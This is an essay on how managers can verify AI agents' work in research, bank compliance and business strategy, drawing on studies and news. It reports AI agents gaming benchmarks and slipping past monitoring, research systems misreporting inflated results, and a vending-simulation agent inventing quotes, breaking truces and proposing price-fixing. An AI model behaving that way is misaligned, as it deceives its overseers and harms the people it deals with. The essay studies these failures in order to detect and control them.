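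In *Technological Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Cardinal (2001) studied output control, behavior control and input control at 57 drug companies. Input control governs the skills and attitudes that researchers bring to the job, so it overlaps with clan control. Input control and output control were associated with more new drugs and more improvements to existing drugs, although she had expected the two kinds of work to call for different controls. Behavior control was also associated with more new drugs, even though developing them is the less predictable kind of work, which Ouchi's table suggests behavior control should help least.

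Cardinal (1991), in *Pursuing Product Modifications and New Products*, an earlier working paper on 45 companies, describes the controls in more detail.

| Control | Linked to more new drugs and improvements | No clear link |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A wide range of scientific specialties, long schooling and contact with outside colleagues | |
| Behavior | Record-keeping and frequent appraisals | Formal rules and where in the hierarchy decisions are made |
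| Output | Judging researchers by how much they produce, and public recognition for achievements | Specific goals |

Ouchi could accept some of this. A chemist's laboratory notebook lets her colleagues see what she has already tried without prescribing what she should try next.

The working paper's evidence has several weaknesses. Research directors described from memory the controls they had used in 1979–1983, and Cardinal compared their answers with drugs approved in 1984–1988. Drugs often take more than ten years to develop, so some of these discoveries probably came before the controls. The companies had about 39 new drugs in total, an average of 0.87 each, and one company had 11 of them. Their laboratories ranged from one employee to 3,356, and a large laboratory is likely to have both more paperwork and more drugs. Cardinal doesn't mention adjusting for size in the working paper.

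Drug research also has an output that much other research lacks, because a regulator eventually decides whether each drug may be sold. The choice between output control and behavior control for AI research likewise depends on how someone can check the result.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proof is the kind of research best suited to output control. A mathematician or an AI model can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A program then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results that Lean has already verified, regardless of who wrote the proof or how they found it.

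In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Many of the results have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that some of the others could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had been checked in Lean, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised 14 more.

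Lean is especially useful when a model attempts so many problems. Suppose a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for each of the other 3,700. If expert reviewers accept every correct proof and only 2% of the wrong ones, they will accept 374 proofs, and 74 of those (about 20%) will be wrong. Lean would reject all 3,700 wrong proofs, unless it had a bug.

Checking proofs without Lean is slow and uncertain. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI presented attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, OpenAI considered at least five of the ten likely to be correct, but that one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong. Six months later, OpenAI's *Ten advances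 in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each with a Lean proof.

### What Lean does not check

Lean checks the statement someone typed, which may differ from the one they meant. For example, mathematicians have long suspected that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Someone might write this in Lean as "above any number, there are primes p and q that differ by at most two". But if they forget to require that p and q be different, an agent can choose the same prime twice. The statement then means only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved over two thousand years ago. Lean would accept the proof, but the original problem would remain unsolved.

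Such mistakes are common enough that Google DeepMind invites people to report and correct them in *Formal Conjectures*, its collection of mathematical problems written in Lean. A person who understands the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. The ten results from August ran to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, but a mathematician who trusts Lean can concentrate on the ten statements.

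Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem is new or important. A company that rewarded its agents for each verified proof could get a million proofs of sums like 212 + 305 = 517. Even a major theorem is of limited use until other mathematicians understand it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the mathematicians advising OpenAI on the release called the release the start of a process, because people need time to fit the work into existing knowledge.

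A correct proof does not show how capable the model is. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. His objection matters to a company deciding whether to buy the model, but not to a mathematician who wants to use a theorem that Lean has verified.

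### When there is a score to improve

Much AI research aims to raise a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten problems of this kind. Each was a way in which AI models misbehave, such as deceiving users or obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes using it on a small model, and saw how the model scored on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

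share of possible improvement = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raised a score from 60% to 80% would achieve half of the possible improvement. The researchers combined these shares across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares and takes the nth root. If a method achieves 0.9 on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 0.6 but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't neglect one benchmark and make up for it on the others, which is the danger Holmstrom and Milgrom described. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions.

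The researchers kept one more benchmark secret to test whether the agents had solved the problem or only learned to do well on the benchmarks. For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The improvements also generally held up in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results did not carry over.

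The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the problems, allowing each person up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, so some of its lead was luck. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high. A manager should therefore test the winning method on new data before trusting its score.

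Some agents tried to exploit this luck. The researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem.

The experiment had other protections against cheating besides the scores. Before each method ran, a monitoring program read its code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent also had to describe the method before seeing its results, and a second program compared the description with the code. The experiment combined output control with a good deal of behavior control, so it doesn't show how well the scores would have worked alone. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid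 detection.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 60 hours of work, but the agent was trying to raise the score on that same audit and could have missed any misbehavior the audit did not cover. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

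### When the question is open

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on research that has no score to improve. It took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that analyzes tables is given data unlike its training data. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper on each question, and the researchers who had submitted the original papers reviewed the results.

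The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing their own computing setup, except for one bug that the researchers fixed. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and their conclusions did not follow from their evidence. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few ways to detect unfamiliar data, and when they failed, it argued that no method of that kind could work.

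Rules about how to work did not prevent this. In trial runs the agents had settled on an idea too early, so the researchers told them to explore for 48 hours before writing. A reviewing agent could waive the rule. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. A stricter rule would have kept it exploring longer, but nobody knows how to write a rule for deciding which ideas are worth pursuing.

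Feedback did not help much either. AI reviewers criticized many of the same faults that the human authors did, and over fifteen rounds of revision the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. We can't tell whether the AI reviewers would recognize good research, because both papers deserved rejection.

The study has only two questions. The human reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. When they repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same faults. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

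The authors could judge these papers well because they had spent months on the same questions, but few companies can spare such reviewers. Ordinary peer review is much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A manager who counts accepted papers is therefore using a poor measure, especially if his agents can easily submit hundreds.

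Both rejected papers were at least obviously bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers might then trust a dangerous model because they believe the research made it safe.

### Faults that a paper hides

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for such errors in two systems that write whole papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule about rows of colored shapes. Since the task was new, the systems could not have seen the answers in training.

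In one experiment, researchers secretly mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a program that didn't use the test answers should have scored at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had tested its program on a smaller or invented set of examples, rather than using the test answers, and did not always disclose this in its papers.

Both systems also let test results influence which experiment they chose to report. This makes a method look better than it is, for the same reason that the best of 150 scores is usually too high. To detect this, Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 then chose that experiment 49% of the time, up from 0% before the swap, and Agent Laboratory chose it 10% of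 the time, up from 1%.

A reader who sees only the finished paper can't know about the experiments the system left out. Luo and colleagues asked an AI model to look for four kinds of fault, first with only the paper and then with the logs and code as well. Half of the projects had the fault in question, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

| Fault | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts with logs and code |
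|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Using test data in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Choosing misleading measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The model did no better than guessing when it had only the paper. It caught 78% of the faults when it had the logs and code, but it also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, so someone should read the logs of any project it flags.

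The researchers added some of the faults by hand because the systems rarely or never produced them. The model also knew which fault to look for. Real faults may be harder to find, but a human expert might notice more than this model did in both the paper and the logs.

These results suggest that Ouchi was only partly right about process knowledge in research. Nobody can write rules that lead to a discovery, but researchers know many rules that help prevent a false one, such as keeping the test data separate until the end. A manager can check whether an agent followed those rules without knowing how to make the discovery.

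### Which results to accept

| Research | Main control | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that Lean has verified | Output control | Read the statement and decide whether it matters |
| A method that raises a score | Output control on a secret test, with behavior control against cheating | Choose what to measure and retest the winner |
| A finding from experiments | Behavior control: check the code and the logs of every run, including those the paper leaves out | Decide whether the experiments answer the question |
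| An open question, or the choice of what to study | Clan control: rely on experienced researchers | Choose the question, judge the ideas and decide when to start again |

Checking a proof written in ordinary prose is output control, because an expert can judge the proof from the page without knowing how the agent found it. But this checking is slow and experts make mistakes, so a Lean version, which software can check, is worth requesting if other work will depend on the theorem.

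A company can add an output check on experimental findings by having a person, or an agent based on a different model, repeat the work. They should work from the paper's description and new data, without having seen the original code. Rerunning the original agent's program is not enough, because if that agent let test data into the training, the program will produce the same inflated score. If they don't get the same result, the company should go back to the logs to find out why.

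The last row is the hardest to hand over to agents. Chen and colleagues found that starting the agents with a human idea did not improve their scores, so experts may not be needed to suggest methods once there is a good measure. But people had chosen the ten problems and the benchmarks, and if they had chosen badly, the agents would have spent 48 hours raising the wrong scores.

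## Compliance

A compliance department tries to keep its company within the law. In a bank, for example, it checks customers' identities and looks for signs of money laundering. Everyone wants fewer violations, but nobody can count the ones the department prevents. A year without a scandal may mean that the department did its job well, that no criminal used the bank, or that one did and nobody noticed.

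Much of what a compliance department produces is proof that it carried out its checks. A software company could delete the record of how an agent wrote a program and the program would still work, but a bank that deleted the records of its identity checks would have very little left to show for them. A manager who judged a compliance agent by outcomes alone would therefore have almost no basis for assessing its work.

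### Work that managers can see but not score

In his 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by what their managers can observe. He called employees' daily activities "outputs" and the effects of those activities "outcomes". Wilson's "outputs" are therefore behavior, such as a police officer's patrols, and a manager who checks them is using behavior control.

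| | Managers can see the effects | Managers cannot see the effects |
|---|---|---|
| Managers can see the activities | Production (a tax office) | Procedural (an army in peacetime) |
| Managers cannot see the activities | Craft (an army at war) | Coping (a school) |

An army in peacetime can inspect its soldiers' training in detail, but it can't find out whether the training works until it fights. During a war, its commanders can see who won a battle, but not what each soldier did.

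Wilson wrote about government, but private organizations also struggle to define success. *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* (Wilson, 1993) lists schools, colleges and hospitals as examples.

Compliance is mostly procedural work in Wilson's classification. A manager can see from an agent's trace that it checked a customer's name against a sanctions list, but not whether this kept a criminal out of the bank. Compliance managers therefore often measure rule-following, as Thompson expected of some managers who are unsure what works. But Wilson's classes depend on what managers can see, not on what they know, so a procedural agency may carefully follow steps that achieve nothing.

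Some legal duties require a company to take a specific step rather than achieve a result. A bank that must verify a customer's identity has done its duty once it makes the check properly, even if the customer later turns out to be a thief. Finding money launderers is harder to reduce to steps, because launderers know many of the same warning signs as investigators and change their methods.

### What prosecutors and regulators ask for

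Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors investigating a company ask whether its compliance program is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith and with enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. Prosecutors were still using the guidance in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Despite reduced enforcement strong compliance programs remain essential*.

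Prosecutors could not answer these questions from the outcome alone. They usually investigate a company because something seems to have gone wrong, so the outcome would count against almost every program. Global Relay's *The DOJ revises Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs to spotlight new tech* quotes a passage that allows prosecutors to credit a program that pays proper attention to high-risk transactions "even if it fails to prevent an infraction", so a company seeking that credit has to show what it did.

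A company may have to show years later how good its compliance program was at the time of an offense. The U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors to consider the program's quality at that time as well as when they decide whether to bring charges. By then, a company that uses AI agents may have replaced the model several times. Mondaq's *AI Model Validation In Regulated Financial Firms* points out that the same prompt can produce different outputs at different times, so rerunning the old model would not settle the matter, and the company needs a record from the day the agent made its decision.

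The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States, suggests what such a record might contain. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its guidance for 2026, advises firms to consider storing prompts and outputs and noting which version of a model they used and when. It also advises firms to consider how to track the actions and decisions of agents, and warns that long chains of reasoning can make a result difficult to trace. These are suggestions, not new rules, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply to work done with AI as they do to any other work.

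Regulators also want to know about results. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* quotes FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, who wants accountable people at each firm "looking at the results, the models, the processes".

In October 2026, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that sets standards for financial regulation, went further by proposing that banks define in advance when an agent must ask a person for approval, depending on the risk, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). The board also withdrew a recommendation to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". It now stresses that agents reason differently from people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is another reason for a bank to spell out more for an agent than for an employee.

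### What an undocumented conclusion is worth

In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) separate the value of an answer from the value of being able to defend it, and argue that an audit conclusion without supporting documents "is not valuable at all". Suppose an agent correctly concludes that a company's accounts are sound but keeps no record of the invoices it compared. An investor can't tell this conclusion from a lucky guess, and the auditor who signs it can't explain why she did.

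In their theory, whether a company can safely hand a task to an outside agent depends on how much it costs to verify the work and whether someone else can take responsibility for it. Copying figures from invoices is easy to check, and a vendor can guarantee the result. When an auditor signs an audit, however, the conclusion is expensive to verify and she remains responsible for it. She can use an outside agent to find unusual payments, but should keep the evidence, review and signature under her control. Regulators may insist on something similar. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, Singapore's central bank holds financial institutions responsible for the AI in their services even when another company built it.

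Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate their theory with examples they chose and do not test it with data. The claim "not valuable at all" also seems too strong, because an agent that suspects fraud but can't document why has still given an investigator somewhere to look. The claim is more convincing about the final audit opinion, which people buy so they can rely on it.

The idea of "rule debt" shows why an agent's trace may be an incomplete record. Suppose a compliance officer adds a line to the agent's prompt telling it to ignore transfers below $1,000 between relatives. That line is now a bank policy, but it may have no owner, no test results and no history of changes. The trace will show that the agent ignored a $900 transfer, but unless the bank also keeps each version of the prompt, it may be unable to show who decided that the agent should ignore such transfers.

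### An agent that is 99% accurate and useless

Banks use software to flag transactions that might involve money laundering. Employees then dismiss most of the alerts and escalate the rest for investigation. According to FINRA's Greg Ruppert, firms are beginning to explore AI agents that monitor such alerts (*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, January 2026).

Suppose a bank's software raises 10,000 alerts, of which 100 involve money laundering. One agent dismisses every alert. Another escalates 75 of the real cases and 5% of the 9,900 false alerts.

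| | Agent that dismisses everything | Agent that investigates |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases escalated | 0 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Innocent cases escalated | 0 | 495 |
| Correct decisions | 9,900 (99%) | 9,480 (94.8%) |
| Share of escalated alerts that are real | None escalated | 75 of 570 (13%) |

A manager should judge an agent by its recall, the share of real cases it escalates, and its precision, the share of escalated alerts that are real. If he went by accuracy, he would choose the agent that does nothing. His staff can measure the other agent's precision by investigating all 570 alerts it escalated, but he can't calculate its recall because he doesn't know about the 25 real cases it dismissed.

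Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, avoided this problem by using synthetic data, in which every alert already had a label. One dataset of 20,000 alerts imitates a real bank's records, and a simulator produced others with known laundering patterns. They counted an agent as correct if it escalated the alerts labeled suspicious. They compared fixed rules with three versions of a system based on a language model. The basic version saw only the alert and some transactions. The second also received bank policies, customer details and similar past cases, and had to cite them. The full version added "counterfactual checks", which change a fact or remove a piece of evidence to see whether the decision and the reasons change.

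| | Fixed rules | Basic version | With evidence | With evidence and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 78% | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| Precision | 18% | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Citations that pointed to evidence in the file | | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences that the cited evidence supported | | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Reacted correctly when key evidence was missing | | 39% | 57% | 76% |

For every 100 real cases, the rules would produce about 433 alerts and catch 78 launderers, while the full version would produce about 142 alerts and catch 75. A conventional machine-learning model that analyzed networks of transactions did nearly as well, with a recall of 71% and a precision of 46%, but it didn't produce written reasons. A bank that has to justify its decisions might therefore prefer the language model mainly for its documentation.

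These figures are encouraging but may not hold in a real bank. The simulated launderers follow programmed patterns, and Torres and colleagues do not name the language models they tested. They also describe software that rejected made-up citations from every version, so it is unclear why 38% of the basic version's citations still referred to sources that did not exist.

Precision also depends on how common real cases are. Suppose 10% of the alerts in a test are real. An agent with the full version's recall and its 53% precision would wrongly escalate about 7.4% of the false alerts. If the bank then used the agent where only 1% of alerts are real, its precision would fall to about 9%, even though it could still distinguish real alerts from false ones equally well.

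### Box-ticking, and how to test for it

Behavior control can lead workers to complete a procedure and forget its purpose. *Two types of bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) distinguishes procedures that help employees master their work from those that management uses to coerce effort and compliance. A checklist that reminds an investigator to look for linked accounts may help her find a money launderer. If she has to fill in 40 boxes before she can close an alert, she may just learn which answers close it fastest.

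Box-ticking may be worse with agents than with employees, even though agents don't get bored with forms, because they write so easily. An employee who submits two pages of reasons for dismissing an alert has probably at least opened the file. An agent can write two pages in seconds about evidence that doesn't exist, as the basic version's citations suggest. A bank that rewards complete files will get them whether or not the alerts were investigated, and the files may even protect it from blame when a launderer gets through.

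The bank can answer this objection by gathering some evidence about results from test cases planted among the real alerts, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images to test their screeners. If the bank plants 50 invented laundering cases and the agent escalates 40, its recall on cases of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%. The agent that dismisses everything would catch none. The bank should plant innocent cases too, because an agent that escalates everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It should also run each case several times, since the agent's answer may vary, and remove the planted cases before anyone reports them to the authorities.

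Planted cases can only test for methods of laundering that someone at the bank has thought of. The agent may also recognize them as tests if they look artificial. The bank can make them more realistic by copying a genuine alert and changing one detail, as Torres and colleagues did in their counterfactual checks. For example, it could take an alert that the agent correctly dismissed and add a series of cash deposits just below the reporting threshold. If the agent dismisses it again for the same reasons, its decision may not depend on those reasons.

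A single result of this kind proves little, because if an alert has three suspicious features, removing one shouldn't necessarily change the decision. That may explain some of the cases where even the full version did not react as Torres and colleagues expected.

The bank can also re-examine a random sample of the alerts its agent dismissed. If the agent dismisses everything, a reviewer who recognizes every real case has about a 95% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300. For the agent that investigates, the chance is only about 55%, because 25 of its 9,430 dismissed alerts are real. A sample of this size can therefore expose a useless agent, but it is not much help in judging which of two decent agents is better.

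Later events also provide evidence of how well a bank's agent reviews alerts. If the police arrest a customer for money laundering, the bank can check whether the agent dismissed any alerts about him. This tests the agent on real criminals rather than scripted cases, but it comes late and covers only those who got caught.

### Where procedure works and where it is empty

Behavior control suits compliance best where the law prescribes a step and software can confirm that the agent took it. Other compliance tasks need more than behavior control, and a few need very little of it.

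| Task | Main control | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Check customers against a sanctions list | Behavior control: software records every search | Planted names, including misspelled ones |
| Sort money-laundering alerts | Behavior control: the agent links each reason to a record, and a person approves high-risk decisions | Planted cases and a sample of dismissed alerts |
| File a required report on time | Output control: software checks the date and the required fields | A sample compared with the original records |
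| Decide whether a new product is legal | Clan control: an experienced lawyer decides | A second lawyer's opinion |

The lawyer can follow a procedure and record which laws she read, but still interpret them incorrectly, and the bank may wait years for a court to rule on her interpretation. An agent can find the relevant laws for her, and software can confirm that they exist.

When a procedure has become a formality, the files often look too similar. An agent may give nearly the same reasons for hundreds of alerts about very different customers. The people reviewing its work may approve 400 files an hour, or one every nine seconds. A check that has never stopped anything is also suspicious, though it might mean that nothing was wrong. Planting a case that the check should stop would help show whether it works.

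Someone also has to open a few files and check whether each step could have served its purpose. A bank might find a dated, correctly labeled sanctions search in all 10,000 files, and then notice that the agent had searched for the customers' account numbers instead of their names.

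## Strategy

A decision to buy another company or enter a new market is hard to judge by its results. A company may make only a few such decisions in a decade, and it can take years to learn whether each was right. By then, a recession or a rival's mistake may have affected the results more than the decision did. There is also no set of rules that ensures success. Managers know to check a firm's accounts before buying it, but that doesn't tell them which firm to buy.

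Work that fails both tests calls for clan control, so a company should leave the final choice of strategy to experienced people it trusts. But preparing for that choice involves forecasts, calculations and lists of options, and a manager can check some of these, whether a person or an AI agent produced them.

### Agreeing on the aim

Suppose a bakery chain with 30 shops buys a rival with 12. Two years later, its sales are up 40% and its debt has tripled. The chief executive, who wanted a bigger company, calls the purchase a success. The family that owns most of the shares calls it a failure, because they wanted to pass on a safe business to their children and one bad year could now put the bank in control. More accurate measurement won't settle their disagreement, because they already agree on every figure.

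In Thompson's terms, their standard is ambiguous, so they can only use a social test, the opinions of people they respect. They would have done better to agree on an aim before the purchase, such as the highest profit over five years while keeping debt below three times annual profit.

An AI agent also needs to be told the aim, because otherwise it will apply priorities that nobody at the company chose. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, asked two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model to rank five groups by priority in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. The version that had not yet been trained to follow instructions and its developer's values put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. The trained version put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The training changed which group the model favored but made its weighting of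 the groups hardly any more equal.

Park deliberately told the models nothing about what the company wanted, so these are only their default priorities. The bakery's owners may still be tempted to let an agent decide when they can't agree. Park suggests that companies will hand over their most contested decisions for this reason, and may lose the ability to resolve such conflicts themselves. This prediction is speculative, but the bakery's owners would still disagree about the aim after the agent had chosen.

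### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People who agree on the aim can still judge a good decision harshly because its result was bad. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that stopped him from working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The average rating was 0.85 when the students read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man died, although the doctor knew the same things in both cases.

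Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the result is no evidence of how well the person decided. Baron and Hershey found it in all five of their experiments.

| People | What they judged | Effect of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.70 points higher |
| 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0 points higher |
| 40 | Gambles, from −30 to 30 | 9.9 points higher |
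| 29 | Doctors' decisions, from −30 to 30, and competence, from 0 to 100 | 2.9 and 3.4 points higher |
| 111 | Whether to let another student choose gambles for them | More willing to let the student choose |

In the third experiment, the outcome of the rejected option also affected people's judgments. They thought better of someone who took a guaranteed $200 if they learned that the gamble he had turned down would have lost. Similarly, directors may admire their own caution if a company they declined to buy later goes bankrupt.

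The last experiment shows how outcome bias can favor the worse decision. Another student chose between an ordinary deck of cards, half of them red, and a deck with an unknown mix. A red card won $20. In some versions, she drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense if her first card was black, because that suggested the unknown deck had few red cards, but less sense if it was red. Yet when she switched after a red card and won again, 13 of 29 people became more willing to let her choose for them and only one became less willing. When she switched after a black card and lost again, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

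Knowing about the problem doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. In the first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, yet their ratings still showed the bias. The effect is far from universal, since the students gave equal ratings to 46% of the matched pairs. But Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with 692 people online and again found that outcomes affected how people rated decisions.

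Outcomes can be fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. If the bakery's purchase fails, the directors may reasonably suspect that the chief executive ignored a warning in the rival's accounts. They could check this if the company had recorded its options, estimates and reasons before the purchase. An AI agent can produce such a record at almost no cost. Someone who doesn't know how the purchase turned out should then judge the record.

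### How little one success proves

Even a fair judge learns little from one result. Suppose one strategist's bets succeed 60% of the time and another's succeed 45% of the time, and each makes one independent bet.

| | Worse strategist succeeds | Worse strategist fails |
|---|---|---|
| Better strategist succeeds | 27% | 33% |
| Better strategist fails | 18% | 22% |

After one bet each, the better strategist is ahead 33% of the time, the worse one is ahead 18%, and they tie 49%. After ten bets each, the better one is ahead 68% of the time, but the worse one is still ahead 18%. They would need about 65 bets each before the better one was ahead 95% of the time. At two big decisions a year, that would take more than 30 years, and a developer would have replaced an AI strategist long before then.

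Real bets are also rarely independent. If a company opens shops in five countries just before a worldwide recession, all five may fail for the same reason, and its directors will learn little more than they would have from one.

### Scoring the forecasts instead

A manager can collect evidence faster by scoring the predictions behind a decision. The bakery might ask its strategist for the probability that the regulator will approve the purchase by June, or that flour will cost at least 10% more by Christmas. The usual measure is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is

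Brier score = (probability of yes − result)² + (probability of no − opposite result)²

where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the opposite result is the reverse. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. A forecaster who gives a 75% chance of approval scores 0.125 if the regulator approves and 1.125 if it doesn't.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If the forecaster believes the chance is 75%, she should expect an average score of 0.375 for saying so. If she claims to be certain, she should expect 0.5, because a quarter of the time she will score 2.

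*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) tested whether it is better to judge forecasters by their accuracy or by how they work. Over ten months, the 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All took a 90-minute course in good forecasting practices, such as checking how often similar events had happened before.

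The researchers then randomly assigned the participants to three groups. They judged the first group only by its Brier scores and the second only by a process score. Half of the process score was based on habits associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and the other half came from trained forecasters' ratings of the participants' written reasons. They judged the third group equally on accuracy and process.

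| What the researchers judged | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of a participant's reasons that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The group judged by accuracy did best, and its lead over the process group was larger on questions that opened later. This favors output control, though the difference between individual forecasters was much smaller, at about 0.02. People who reported using the guidelines more were also more accurate, so the guidelines do not explain the process group's lower accuracy. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who answer only for results are freer to experiment when circumstances change.

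The process group's explanations persuaded more readers, but the resulting changes improved accuracy no more than those prompted by the other groups. A manager who finds an AI agent's reasoning convincing should therefore still check the agent's record.

These forecasters had many questions with clear answers, which they learned within months. Strategy offers much less feedback. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation, found that holding people accountable generally didn't improve their judgments on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made them worse. The bakery should therefore score predictions about approvals and prices, but it would learn much less from scoring a single prediction about its profit in ten years.

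### AI agents that run a business

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, setting prices, ordering stock and negotiating with suppliers. According to TechFeed, a Japanese-language technology site, the agent starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance at the end. Claude Opus 5 took first place in July 2026 with an average of $11,181.87 over five runs.

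Averaging five runs makes this output much easier to measure than that of a real strategy, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. If luck typically moves the balance in one run by $2,000, it moves the average of five independent runs by only about $900. Andon Labs can also give another model the same task. The bakery can buy its rival only once, and it can't test a different strategist under the same conditions. It could simulate its own market, but it would have to guess how customers and competitors would react, which is much of what it wants to find out.

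The bank balance also doesn't show how the agent earned the money. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol, in a competitive version of the test where agents can trade with and email each other. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces with other agents, compared with two for GPT. It noted that price-fixing could violate American antitrust law but later proposed similar arrangements. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. Withholding a refund raises the balance, and a fine for price-fixing would lower it only if the designers had included one in the simulation.

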